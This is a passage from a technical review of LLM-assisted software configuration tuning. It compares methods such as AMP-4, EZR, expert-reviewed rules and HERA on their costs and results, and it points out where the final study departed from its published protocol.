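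It is also unclear how much the experts' corrections contributed, because the study did not test the LLM's original claims without review. The experts left most of those claims unchanged, so a short, fixed list of rules might have worked nearly as well without the corrections. Even an uncorrected list would have had an advantage over AMP-3, which wrote new rules for every run.

Preparing the rules also took extra measurements. To find puzzling failures to ask about, Srinivasan and Menzies looked up an estimated 6 to 48 results per expert, on top of the 24 labels in each search. They gave the searches only the rules, not the scores, but the failures still influenced the questions and therefore the rules. Tuning a system only once would take up to 72 measurements, and EZR might do better with 72 labels than it did with 24.

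### What the improvements cost

These are the average costs of one search:

| Method | LLM calls | LLM cost (US cents) | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EZR | 0 | 0 | 0.04 seconds |
| Single-prompt warm start | 1 | 0.03 | 2.4 seconds |
| Documents | 1 | 0.02 | 9.2 seconds |
| Scouting | 2 | 0.04 | 21 seconds |
| AMP-2 | 2 | 0.07 | 40 seconds |
| AMP-3 | 3 | 0.15 | 80 seconds |
| AMP-4 | 7 | 0.54 | 3.5 minutes |

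AMP-4 processes about 15 times as much text as the single prompt, but the added expense is negligible. The 3.5 minutes it needs for its prompts can matter when measurements are fast. In the database study by Li and colleagues, each measurement takes two minutes, so 24 measurements take 48 minutes, and EZR could make one or two more in the time AMP-4 needs for its prompts. If a measurement takes a second, EZR could make about 200 more, and AMP-4 would be a poor choice.

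Expert review needs only one LLM call per search once the rules are written. Writing them took 6 to 10 email exchanges per expert, spread over 5 to 17 days. The first reply was up to 19 lines long, and later replies were one to three lines. Srinivasan and Menzies did not record how many minutes the experts spent. This effort is easier to justify for a system that needs regular retuning, because the same rules can guide every search.

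SynthCore's main cost is its labels, but repeatedly prompting a costlier model can also be expensive. Senthilkumar and Menzies were quoted $5,000 to $20,000 to run their experiments on DeepSeek-R1. The experiments had 20 runs of ten sessions on each of 49 datasets, so each run would have cost about $5 to $20. The price was high partly because, by their description, each session gave the LLM the settings of every unmeasured row.

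### Why the 2025 decline disappeared

In 2025, the single-prompt warm start did worse as the number of inputs grew, but this did not happen in the November 2026 results. Several things changed between the studies, and any of them could have contributed to the difference.

The two studies differ in their model and, slightly, in their search rule. The 2025 results came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, while the newer study used GPT-OSS-120B, which may encode more information about these systems or make better use of the examples. Both studies used the exploit rule, but the newer version ranks the measured rows by their average shortfall across the objectives instead of their worst shortfall.

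The datasets are probably the same 49, sorted differently. The list in Senthilkumar and Menzies splits into exactly 15, 17 and 17 datasets if those with 11 inputs count as medium. Three of those datasets counted as high-dimensional in 2025.

The most likely explanation is the change in the methods compared. The Gaussian process was the strongest method on wide tables in 2025, but the 2026 study left it out. A method's place in the best group depends on the other methods in the comparison, so leaving out the Gaussian process could have raised the single prompt's count on wide tables, while adding AMP-4 and EZR could have lowered it on narrow ones. The results are compatible with a Gaussian process still beating an LLM warm start when there are many inputs.

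The omission is surprising because the study's plan included that comparison. In a protocol published in February 2026, Srinivasan and Menzies listed the Gaussian process as one of three baselines and called it the state of the art for high-dimensional problems in this field. The final study replaced it with EZR and recursive random projection.

The protocol described a fourth strategy, in which the LLM would first tune only the most important settings and then add the others in stages. A program would have ranked the settings using just four measured rows, which is very little evidence for ranking 20 or more settings. The final study also omits this strategy and a planned analysis of which kinds of knowledge helped most.

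Srinivasan and Menzies also changed how they measured success. They had planned to score the best configuration the LLM proposed, but the final study scores the best one found by the end of the search. The new measure is more practical for someone tuning a system, but it doesn't directly answer their first research question, whether knowledge helps an LLM propose better starting configurations. The final paper cites the protocol but doesn't explain any of these changes.

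### How strong EZR is as a rival

EZR is at least a strong replacement for the Gaussian process. In *Which Optimizer, At What Budget?*, Ganguly and Menzies (2026) ran 20 search methods on 106 MOOT tasks. EZR won overall with 30 and 50 labels, ahead of the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator and SMAC, which predicts outcomes with a random forest. Differential evolution, which creates new configurations by combining earlier ones, won with 100 and 200 labels.

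That tournament included no Gaussian processes or LLM methods, so it can't fill the gap. It also suggests that EZR isn't the best rival for every wide table. For tasks with several objectives and very many possible configurations, Ganguly and Menzies recommend LINE at every budget they tested. LINE spreads its measurements across the table instead of learning from each result. The NASA project simulations would fall into this class, but Srinivasan and Menzies did not test LINE on them.

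Simple methods do well on these tables partly because the rows are less varied than the number of columns suggests. *How Low Can You Go?* describes a dataset of 10,000 rows that the researchers divided into 4,096 cells (four dimensions with eight intervals each). Only about 100 cells contained rows. A few dozen well-chosen labels can cover much of such a table, which leaves an LLM little room to improve on EZR.

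### Letting the LLM choose the search method

Problems with hundreds of settings leave more room for improvement, and researchers outside the group behind MOOT have used them to compare LLM methods with strong Gaussian-process searches. In *Agentic High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization with Hypothesis- and Evidence-Guided Search*, Gao, Xue and colleagues (2026) first compared searches on four artificial functions with 100 to 300 unnamed variables, allowing each search 100 measurements. Three existing LLM-based systems, including LLAMBO, did worse than the strong numerical methods on every function.

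In their own system, HERA, the LLM instead decides which of five search methods a numerical program should use. The LLM may propose one starting configuration, but the program chooses every later one. Each method makes a different assumption about the problem, such as that only a few settings matter, or that it is best to stay close to the best configuration so far. After a block of up to 50 measurements, the LLM looks at the results and decides whether to switch methods.

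On the four artificial functions, HERA came first once, second once and third twice, so it roughly kept up with the best numerical methods. On three of them, it also beat a simple program that switched between the same five methods according to their recent success. The LLM's choices therefore seem to have had some value even without variable names.

HERA did better on eight realistic tasks with 60 to 256 variables, such as designing cars and controlling simulated robots. Its average result was better than that of the best classical method on six of them. On the other two, both from car design, a Gaussian process that searched all the variables at once was better.

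HERA received a description of each task and the classical methods did not, so the comparison wasn't equal. When Gao and colleagues removed the descriptions, HERA did worse on most tasks, especially planning a rover's route (60 variables) and controlling a four-legged robot (216 variables). It also almost stopped proposing starting configurations. Much of its advantage on those two tasks may therefore have come from a single well-informed first guess. Giving the same guess to an ordinary Gaussian process would test this.
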